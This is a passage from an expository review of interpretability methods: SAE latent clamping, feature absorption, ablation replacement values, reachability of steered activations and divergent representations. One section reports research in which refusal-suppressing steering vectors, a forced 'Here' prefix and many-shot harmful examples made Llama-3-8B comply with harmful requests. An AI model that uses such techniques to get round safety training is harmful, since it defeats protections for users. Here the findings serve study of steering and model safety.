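| Edit on the word "short" | f₀ (starts with S) | f₁ (is "short") |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Zero A | 1 | 1 |
| Zero B | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp A at 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Zero B and clamp A at 1 | 1 | 0 |

Zeroing A does nothing, so a researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use the first letter here, although f₀ is still present at full strength. Zeroing B is a fat-handed edit to the word's identity, f₁, because it also removes the first letter. If the network can then no longer name the letter, the researcher may attribute this to the loss of f₁ when the loss of f₀ caused it. Removing f₁ alone requires clamping both A and B at once.

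Switching B on is less of a problem. The word "short" starts with S by definition, so an edit that makes the network represent that word should also turn on f₀. But switching B off should leave f₀ unchanged, because a word can start with S without being "short".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault and reproduced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, one latent fired for feature 0 except when feature 1 was present, and another wrote the sum of the two features' directions. The other two features were unaffected. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's training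 loss in this setting.

They then studied Gemma-2-2B with prompts that ask for a word's first letter. They kept ε in their ablations and measured the outcome as the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the other letters. In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", though the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

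Latent 1085 was only about a fifth as aligned with a probe for S as latent 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing latent 1085 affected spelling much more than zeroing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the S direction from latent 1085 and then ablated what remained, the effect was no longer significant, so the latent's influence on spelling came from the S direction it had absorbed.

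"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates the ablation effect. The method also can't detect absorption after layer 17, because by then attention heads have moved the first-letter information to the last token position.

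### Splitting, hedging and newer designs

In feature splitting, several narrower latents divide a concept between them. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Each is easy to interpret, but zeroing one leaves "starts with L" unchanged on words the other covers. Averaging the effect of zeroing one latent over both kinds of word would mix real effects with zeros.

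Feature hedging affects SAEs that have too few latents. Suppose an SAE has one latent for two correlated features, f₀ and f₁, and f₁ is present in 30% of the cases where f₀ is. If the latent always fires at 1 when f₀ is present, the direction with the smallest average squared error is f₀ + 0.3f₁. Zeroing the latent removes f₀, but it also subtracts 0.3f₁, even when the activation contains no f₁.

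Adding latents to an SAE makes hedging less likely but absorption more likely. Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, train nested dictionaries, the smallest of which has to reconstruct activations without the more specific latents in the larger ones. This discourages absorption but exposes the small inner dictionaries to hedging. In July 2026, Bal still described absorption as a failure that changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't resolve. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical result that SAEs can't fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

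### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Absorption occurs when one feature implies another. Bal found silent latents even for features with no such relation, in a small network that had to fit 32 synthetic features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction. Bal counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90, then presented each feature alone 500 times to see whether its latent fired.

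In a good SAE, which recovered all 22 features, two of the matching latents never fired. In a deliberately poor one, 17 of the 22 (77%) never fired. The paper's abstract presents this 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but SAEs with that setting recovered only about 11% of the features, so most of the 17 must have been poor matches. In a second run with retrained SAEs, which allows a fairer comparison, the matching latent never fired for 3 of 18 recovered features in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one.

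The two silent matches in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999. Each feature shared an axis with another feature that pointed the opposite way. The SAE had learned one latent for each axis, and since a latent's strength can't be negative, the latent fired for only one feature of the pair. Latent 78, for example, fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8.

Zeroing latent 78 while feature 8 was on had no effect, but pushing the activation backwards along the latent's direction raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. The failed ablation shows only that the SAE doesn't assign feature 8 to this latent. Because h = ĥ + ε, the feature must be represented in another term of the reconstruction ĥ or in the error ε.

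Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, defining each by eight prompts that involved it and eight that didn't. With the threshold for a match lowered to 0.5, seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired. Zeroing the latent changed the scores of a concept's own words a median of 1.6 times as much as the scores of other concepts' words (95% interval 0.05 to 5.3). The sample is small, and the concept directions were mean differences, which may have been contaminated. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

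### Effects that change with the prompt

Zeroing a latent always subtracts a multiple of the same direction, but later layers can make the effect on the output differ from prompt to prompt. Hoang and colleagues measured this in Gemma-2-2B with three kinds of SAE. They zeroed each latent on up to 64 prompts where it was active and compared the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. The table covers latents that an automated search selected for changing a city's country and that were active on at least eight prompts.

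| SAE design | Latents tested | Effects in one consistent direction | Effects with some other low-dimensional structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

They also selected latents that were active on nearly all prompts in tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule stated in the prompt. Only three of the 239 latents, counted separately for each task and SAE design, had a consistent direction. Still, in a task where certain words in the prompt determine a label, zeroing nine of these latents in the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing similarly active sets of nine left it at 93.6% on average.

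An edit isn't fat-handed just because its effect varies. As Hoang and colleagues point out, a latent that helps with copying should affect the score for "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Their comparison also covers the whole vocabulary, so a latent could reliably raise the score for "France" while its effects on thousands of other words varied. But the results make it risky to generalise from a few prompts, as with steering vectors.

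### Choosing a latent and predicting its effect

Researchers often choose latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why this may not identify the latents that affect the behaviour. In its simplest example, two numbers in the activation are always equal and the output copies the second. A probe on the first number predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but editing it doesn't change the output. More prompts wouldn't help, because the two numbers are equal on every prompt.

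They tested four models on tasks such as recalling facts and simple arithmetic, keeping ε throughout. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed that probability. Zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

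The gradient of the output gives a better prediction. To a first approximation, a clamp at one position changes the output by:

(c − zⱼ)(dⱼ · gradient)

Among ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the sign of the effect correctly 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for probes. The probes scored below chance partly because they read only the last position, so they predict no change for a latent that fires only at earlier positions. Guo and colleagues count that prediction as wrong. Gradients become unreliable for large edits. At five times a latent's maximum activation, the real effect of steering differed from the gradient estimate by more than half for most latents.

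A gradient predicts the effect of adding dⱼ, including any effect of other features that dⱼ contains, so it can't separate them. Duan tried to predict such side effects before steering, for 300 latents in each of four models. The predictors included how close a latent's direction lies to those of other latents and how strongly it affects the output scores directly. Duan measured two outcomes:

- Stability: how similar the direction of the effect on the output is across prompts, from 0 to 1.
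- Collateral: how many latents at a later layer change by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

Duan then ranked new latents by how cleanly they should steer and tested the top and bottom groups on new text.

| Model | Stability (predicted clean / messy) | Collateral (predicted clean / messy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
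| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

Both differences were significant for GPT-2, but only the stability difference was significant for Pythia, and only the collateral difference for Gemma and Llama. The best single predictor also varied between models. Screening latents this way may save some effort, but the gains are modest. The collateral measure also counts downstream effects as well as side effects.

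### Coffee and coffins

Researchers at Anthropic popularised clamping SAE latents with demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated these experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with published SAEs and reproduced the basic effect. A latent automatically labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening the latent changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

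Other latents didn't match their labels. A latent labelled "references to coffee" at layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it on a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". This is a fat-handed edit to the concept of coffee, but it may be quite a clean edit to the string "coff". Clamping another latent, whose label mentioned exposure to hazards, also suppressed the word "exposure" in a passage about photography.

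Labels were no better at telling latents apart. Five latents at layer 18 had labels about coffee, and each responded about as much to terms chosen to fit the other four labels as to terms chosen to fit its own. The effect of an edit also depended on its strength. With a tennis latent at a coefficient of 1, the model's answer about its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a coefficient of 2. Testing only the lower coefficient would have shown a clear effect on the output but no sign of the labelled concept.

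These are individual cases, chosen to test whether the demonstrations generalise, so they don't show how often labels are wrong. But they show that a successful clamp can confirm a label only if the test includes prompts, such as the funeral prompt, for which the label and its rivals imply different outputs.

### From a latent to a feature

Clamping a latent while holding ε and the other strengths fixed is an ideal intervention on one term of the SAE's sum. It can show that, on the prompts tested, the output depends on how much of dⱼ the activation contains. Supporting a claim about a feature also requires evidence that the term corresponds to that feature.

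Suppose a researcher zeroes the "starts with S" latent on a hundred S words and the network still spells nearly all of them correctly. The latent may have been inactive on many of those words, so the first step is to separate the words where zeroing it changed the activation from those where it didn't. The researcher can then probe for the letter in the reconstruction error ε and in the other latents' contributions. If the letter can still be decoded from them, the failed ablation provides little evidence about whether the network uses that information.

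If the spelling does change, the researcher still has to find out which part of dⱼ caused the change. Using the method that Chanin and colleagues applied to latent 1085, the researcher can split dⱼ into a part along the letter's direction and a remainder, then remove each part separately. This requires a good independent estimate of the letter's direction, and an estimate from a probe may also include correlated features.

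Running the edited activation through the encoder again can also reveal changes in latents that were not clamped. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, adding 2d₁ reduced feature 2's readout to 0. An encoder that reads along those directions would therefore return 0 for latent 2, although the clamp left its strength in the SAE's sum at 1. The clamp sets a latent's strength in that sum, but it does not determine what a later component reads from the activation.

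Changing the output by clamping a latent is weak evidence that the SAE learned real features in training. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with frozen random encoders and decoders did about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing. Running the same clamps on such an SAE would be a useful control.

Some claims don't depend on each latent matching a single feature. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted the profession, then zeroed the latents that a person judged irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. They measured both the concept they wanted to remove and the one they wanted to keep, so the result supports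 a claim about the whole set of latents even if some were split or mislabelled.

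## Setting an activation to a value no input could produce

An SAE latent is zero on most inputs, so zeroing it gives it a value it usually has. Clamping it to ten times its maximum, or replacing a whole vector with zeros, may create an activation that no input would produce. Such an edit can still be surgical, changing only its target. But philosophers disagree about whether an intervention must also be possible, and in what sense.

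The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two conceptions of intervention. A setting intervention on a variable X, like Pearl's do-operator, puts no restriction on X's new value or on how that value could come about. On the possibility-constrained conception, X causes Y only if some possible intervention on X would change Y.

### The moon and the raven

An intervention can count as "possible" even if nobody could carry it out. Perhaps no physical process could change only the moon's pull on the oceans. Moving the moon might take another massive object, whose gravity would also act on the oceans, violating M2. Woodward still accepts that the moon's gravity causes the tides, because Newtonian theory determines what the tides would do if only the moon's pull were different.

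Woodward requires an intervention to be coherent, meaning that we can describe it consistently and that a well-supported theory determines its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* give the example of the Dirac delta function, which represents a push delivered in a single instant. Presumably no real push happens in an instant, but physicists can still calculate how a system would respond to an instantaneous one.

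Turning a raven into a lizard fails this requirement. We could define a variable "animal" with the values "raven", "lizard" and "kitten", and write an equation that links it to being warm-blooded. On the setting conception, switching the variable from "lizard" to "kitten" changes the equation's output, so being a kitten counts as a cause of warm-bloodedness. But we have no coherent idea of how the same animal could change from a lizard into a kitten. Philosophers who find such claims unclear prefer claims about things biologists could change, such as the genes behind a raven's colour.

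The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman similarly argued for well-defined interventions in a 2008 paper on whether obesity shortens life. People could lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, and these may affect lifespan differently. The effect of weight itself is therefore ambiguous, like the effect of total cholesterol.

Alexander Reutlinger criticises the possibility constraint. Pearl had written that causation disappears from a model of the whole universe, because nothing remains outside it to intervene. Reutlinger replied in 2012 that we can still imagine the universe in a different state and use the laws of nature to work out what would follow. Reutlinger argues that if interventions need only be logically possible, they add nothing to the theory, because the laws already determine the answer.

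Calculation alone doesn't show which way causation runs. In an example the encyclopedia's notes credit to Christopher Hitchcock, we could rearrange the equation for the tides and calculate how the moon's gravity would differ if the tides were different, but the tides don't cause the moon's gravity. Possible interventions do show the direction, because some interventions on the moon's gravity would change the tides, while none on the tides would change the moon's gravity.

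### Writing any vector into a network

Neural networks meet Woodward's requirement more easily than the moon does. A researcher can set an activation to any values, and the weights determine what the later layers compute from it. The researcher can run the edited network to see the result, without needing a theory to predict it. Hitchcock's problem doesn't arise either, because the order of the layers fixes the direction of causation. For example, overwriting a vector at layer 10 can change layer 11 but not layer 9.

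This holds when the target is the vector, but an edit to a concept variable can still be ill defined, like turning a raven into a lizard. Suppose a probe gives ordinary statements a truth score between −3 and 3, and a researcher steers one statement to a score of 40. The edited vector is well defined, but it isn't clear what it would mean for the network to represent a statement as that true. The researcher can report how the network responded to the vector, but has little basis for calling the result an effect of truth.

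Reachability is a stronger condition than coherence. A value is reachable at a cell if at least one prompt produces it there. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length but a continuum of possible vectors, so in exact arithmetic nearly every vector is unreachable.

### Each vector identifies its prompt

Results from 2025 and 2026 make this more precise. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. For two prompts s and s′, they consider the squared distance between these vectors as a function of the network's weights θ:

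D(θ) = ‖h(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖²

If the network consists of sufficiently smooth components, D is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The paper constructs weights for which D isn't zero, which rules out the first case. It then shows that the probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps from a random start.

They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two different prompts that produced the same activations. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt from its activations by trying tokens one by one at the first position until one matches, then moving on to the next.

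The proof covers neither activation functions with sharp corners nor rounding. Rounding matters in principle. GPT-2 Small accepts about 10^4814 prompts of the maximum length, but at 16-bit precision one of its residual-stream vectors can take only about 10^3699 values, so some prompts must produce the same vector.

In the earlier example of activation patching, a researcher copies the country vector from "The capital of France is" into the run on "The capital of Germany is" at layer 4. Each vector is reachable, but the theorem implies that the combination almost certainly isn't. The vector in the last column identifies the whole Germany prompt, while the patched one identifies a prompt that begins "The capital of France", and no prompt fits both. Swapping the country's vector is equivalent to changing the prompt only at the bottom of the grid, before information has moved between columns.

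Internal edits would be pointless if they were allowed only when some prompt could produce the whole edited layer. Running that prompt would give the later layers the same activations and so produce the same output, without any edit. Patching is informative because it changes one piece of information and leaves the rest alone, which creates combinations of activations that no prompt can produce.

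### Looking for a prompt that matches steering

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) extended the proof to steering. They show that adding a vector at every token position almost surely produces an activation that no prompt produces, whether the vector is random or a difference of means. A researcher could construct a vector that exactly turns one prompt's activation into another's at one position, but the steered activation would almost surely differ from the second prompt's at the next position.

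They also searched for prompts that match steered activations in three small models, using steering vectors that suppress refusal or induce an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed on steered ones at the first token, for every model and prompt. When they took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as usual.

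SipIt searches only prompts of the original length, so another experiment tried longer prompts that began with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often complied with a new harmful request. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, so the examples seem to make the model comply in a different way than steering does.

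The theorem is a limited objection to steering because it concerns only exact matches between steered activations and those that prompts produce. Adding a random vector of length 0.000000001 would also almost surely make an activation unreachable, with no noticeable effect on the output. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether some prompt produces an activation close to a steered one. Their searches provide more evidence about this than the theorem does, but they cover a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

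### Which claims need reachable values

Write f(h) for the output that the later layers compute from an activation h, with everything else held fixed. A researcher who changes the output with an edit could make either of these claims:

- f(h) ≠ f(h′) for some values h and h′.
- f(h) ≠ f(h′) for some reachable values h and h′.

The first claim is about the function that the weights compute, and a single edit is enough to prove it, whether or not any prompt could produce the edited value. For some purposes this is the claim that matters. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also steer it by editing its activations, so a developer who releases the weights needs to know how the model behaves when its activations take values no prompt could produce.

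People who say that a network uses an activation to produce its answers usually mean roughly that the activation helps explain why the network answers different prompts differently. The dormant coordinate in Makelov and colleagues' example counts as a cause of the output in Woodward's theory, since intervening on it would change the output. But it can't explain a difference between the network's answers to two ordinary prompts, because it is zero on both.

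Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that forces the model's answer to begin with "Here". The table shows how often each version of Llama-3-8B complied with harmful requests.

| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat version | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Version trained to resist edits to its activations | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Steering worked on both models, but the text attack worked only on the first. This shows that a successful steering experiment is weak evidence about what users could achieve with prompts. It doesn't show that the second model is safe, because another text attack might succeed against it.

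Even for claims about real inputs, whether some input could produce the exact activation is a poor test. A prompt of random characters can produce activations quite unlike those of ordinary text, and an activation that no input could produce may differ from an ordinary one only in the tenth decimal place. A researcher studying ordinary behaviour therefore needs to know how far the edit moves the activation from its usual range, and whether later layers process the result differently.

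### Choosing a replacement value

Ablation is the simplest case of this problem, because the researcher has to replace the original activation with something. Suppose one activation in a network is 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular, and both are equally common. A later component subtracts 5 and uses the result, 1 or −1, as a plural score. The table shows what happens when a researcher replaces the activation.

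| Replacement | New value | Plural score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 26 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled from a random input | 4 or 6 | −1 or 1 | 2 |

Replacing an activation with a value that some input could produce is not always the least disruptive choice. In this example, setting the activation to zero makes every subject look five times as singular as any real one. No input could produce the mean either, but it does the least damage because the later component treats it as neither singular nor plural. The resampled value is always one that an input could produce, but half the time it gives the later component the wrong information.

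Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which an ablation can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that it never encountered in training. They want to measure deletion alone, so they replace the activation with the constant a* that does the least harm on average:

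a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with a, original output)

L measures the change in the output. In practice, the constant starts at the mean and is adjusted by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less harm on average than a*, because a random replacement's average harm is an average over constants, and each constant does at least as much harm as a*. In the plural example, a* is 5, the same as the mean.

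Only resampling guarantees a value that some input could produce. The rest of this ranking is rough because it depends on which part of the network the researcher ablates.

| Replacement | Reachable by itself? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled value | Always | May conflict with the surrounding activations |
| Mean | Usually not | May fall in a gap between groups of real values |
| Learned constant | Usually not | Gradient descent can move it anywhere that lowers the loss |
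| Gaussian noise | Almost never | Breaks relations between the numbers |
| Zero | Depends on the place | Often far from every real value |

The mean is a better replacement value than noise because it preserves linear relations. If two numbers in a vector are always equal, their means are also equal, whereas independent noise makes them differ. Zero is an ordinary value for an SAE latent, or for a neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, but it may be quite abnormal for the output of an attention head. The 2026 paper *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means for this reason.

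### How far the results depend on the choice

The image models DINOv2 and DINOv3 represent an image as a sequence of tokens, and some versions include registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports that zeroing the registers in a small DINOv3 model reduced its classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing the registers with their means, matched noise or registers from other images left accuracy at about 62%.

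So the network needs something resembling a register, but for this task it doesn't need the one computed from the image. Replacing a token with its mean isn't always harmless, though. In the same models, doing this to the token that summarises the whole image reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as zeroing it.

Noise can mislead researchers about language models too. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of disrupting a prompt before restoring individual activations in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). One adds strong Gaussian noise to the key words' embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The other swaps the words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, the peak measured importance of the middle MLP layers for recalling facts was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

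Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model chooses between two names. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy a name gave 58% of their attention to the correct one. Swapping names preserved this pattern with the names reversed, but with noise the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide these name-copying heads recovered the normal preference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. They recommend swapping words where possible, although they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

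The choice of replacement value also affects which components researchers include in a circuit, a set of components and connections thought to carry out a task. To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the original performance remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing names recovered 87% of the logit gap when they replaced the other components' activations with means. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that resampling gave lower scores than means. Other reasonable changes, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, also changed the score, sometimes to above 100%.

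Miller and colleagues explain part of this with a tiny network compiled from a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are x. One connection carries information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes when judged against the zero-ablation circuit, but all matched the resampling circuit perfectly.

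*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the same difference by splitting a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both the mean activation and the input-dependent term δ(x), while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Which to use depends on the mechanism being studied. For the task of choosing names, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to find the one that selects which name.

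Li and Janson attribute to spoofing any harm an ablation does beyond that of replacing the activation with the best constant. In the plural example, zeroing the activation causes an error of 26, with 1 coming from losing the information about the subject and 25 from losing the constant 5. Li and Janson would count the 25 as spoofing, but a researcher who wants to know everything the component contributes could reasonably count it as part of the component's effect.

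The share is large in practice. For the median component on the task of choosing names, the best constant did only 11% as much harm as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. Wang and colleagues' circuit also looked close to optimal with learned constants, since the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. With means, resampled values or activations from matched prompts, automatic searches found smaller circuits with about 85% less error than theirs.

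Learned constants can supply the most common answer in the dataset, because the researcher fits them to preserve the network's output. If nine prompts in ten had the answer "Paris", the fitting could produce a constant that promotes "Paris". When a researcher fits constants for all the components outside a circuit, some of the circuit's apparent success may come from the constants.

The choice of replacement value sometimes has little effect on the result. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on a set of school maths problems by 41%, and replacing them with means cut it by 36%. Zeroing five random heads cut it by about 6%. Both replacements support the conclusion that the first five heads matter for the task.

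In some cases, a better experimental design makes the results depend less on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a search for backup heads, which take over when other heads stop working. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 (with zeros) and 0.75 (with means), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that also took account of what happens when other heads are ablated scored at least 0.94 with each of zeros, means, noise and resampled values.

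*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends varying the replacement, such as the strength of added noise, and reporting how the circuit changes. Even if the circuit changes, the network may be using the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying sequences made of common or rare tokens. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They varied the inputs, but the same test would work for replacement values. A researcher who finds one circuit with zeros and another with means can evaluate each under both replacements before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

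## Testing whether an edited activation is abnormal and whether that matters

Researchers can measure how far an edit moves an activation from those the network normally produces. It is harder to tell whether the distance matters, because some abnormal activations have no effect on later layers and others have a large effect. Satchel Grant, Simon Jerome Han, Alexa Tartaglini and Christopher Potts work on both problems in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call an edited activation divergent if it falls outside the set of natural activations for the class that the edit is meant to produce.

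### Why swapping one coordinate can leave the normal range

Suppose the natural activations at some cell have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. If a researcher copies the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r), the result is (r, r), and its distance from the centre is:

√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 41% further out than any natural activation. No swap can land further out, because neither coordinate of a point in the disc is larger than r.

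Grant and colleagues prove that a set M avoids the problem, meaning every possible swap between its points stays inside M, only if M contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. To see why, choose for each coordinate any value that some point in M has. Start from a point with the first chosen value, copy in the second value from a point that has it, and continue through the coordinates. Each swap stays in M, so the final point, which has all the chosen values, is in M too. Among convex shapes, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes aligned with the axes contain every such combination.

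For example, if the coordinates were country and language, some natural activations would have to represent Japan with French, and others France with Japanese. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its own axes, but this helps only if the natural activations form a box aligned with those axes.

### How far common edits move activations

Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the earth mover's distance. If you picture two sets of activations as two piles of earth, this is the smallest average distance the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other. In the earlier example of plural and singular subjects, half the natural activations were 6 and half were 4. Mean ablation sets them all to 5, which is 1 away from each natural value, so the distance is 1. Resampling leaves half at 6 and half at 4, so the distance is 0 even though many prompts now have the wrong value. A low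 distance therefore doesn't guarantee that each activation suits its prompt.

Two samples of natural activations also differ a little by chance, so Grant and colleagues subtracted the distance between natural samples. They tested three methods:

- Mean-difference patching, which adds a mean-difference vector, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer.
- SAE reconstruction of 2,000 activations at layer 25 of the same model, without clamping any latent.
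- Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap, on 1,000 activations in a Llama-based model.

All three moved activations further from the natural ones than the baseline. The earth mover's distance is in the same units as the activations, so comparing it between layers or models can be misleading. It also didn't always match what Grant and colleagues saw when they plotted the activations.

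### Changes that later layers ignore

An abnormal activation does no harm to many claims if the next layer can't detect what is abnormal about it. Suppose the next layer computes:

output 1 = h₁ − h₂

output 2 = 2h₁ − 2h₂

Adding 100 to both h₁ and h₂ leaves the outputs unchanged, however unusual the new values are. This means that the direction (1, 1) is in the layer's null space. Many networks also use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so changing a ReLU's input from −1 to −50 doesn't change its output.

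Divergence can also be harmless when two concepts vary together. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate b, and natural activations include (a, b) = (5, 4) and (1, 2). Patching b from the second into the first gives (5, 2), a combination that never occurs naturally. But b is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. Adding 100 to both h₁ and h₂ doesn't affect a claim about the outputs, but it would affect a claim about the separate terms h₁ and −h₂, which change by 100 and −100. In slides about the paper, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a" pathway that performs some computation with finding "the" pathway. An edit that works through a normally inactive circuit can support the first claim but not the second.

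### A patch that switches on a silent unit

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or causes "dormant" changes in behaviour. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output when an edit activates it. The dormant coordinate in Makelov and colleagues' example is a hidden pathway.

Their own example is a tiny network with four inputs and three units:

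u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural activations. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows show the result of adding this difference to the class-B activations.

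| Activation | Values | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The edit flips both activations to class A, so a researcher who counted successes would score it at 100%. B2 flips through u₁, which the network also uses for A1. But B1 flips through u₃, which is zero on all four natural activations, so its flip is no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

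To confirm that divergence caused the flip, Grant and colleagues project the patched B1 onto the convex hull of class A, the smallest convex shape that contains the class's natural activations. The hull here is the line segment from A1 to A2. Its nearest point to the patched B1 is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units and the score are zero. The flip disappears, and they conclude that it depended on leaving the natural range.

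This check is weaker than it looks, because the network assigns the mean of class A's own activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), to class B. The hull therefore contains activations that no natural input produces and that the network doesn't classify as class A. The patched B2 projects onto the same point, so it also fails the check, even though it flipped through a unit that the network normally uses.

Checking which units switch on works better here. This check flags the patched B1 because u₃ is on, which never happens for a natural activation, and it passes the patched B2.

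### Changes that stay dormant until the context changes

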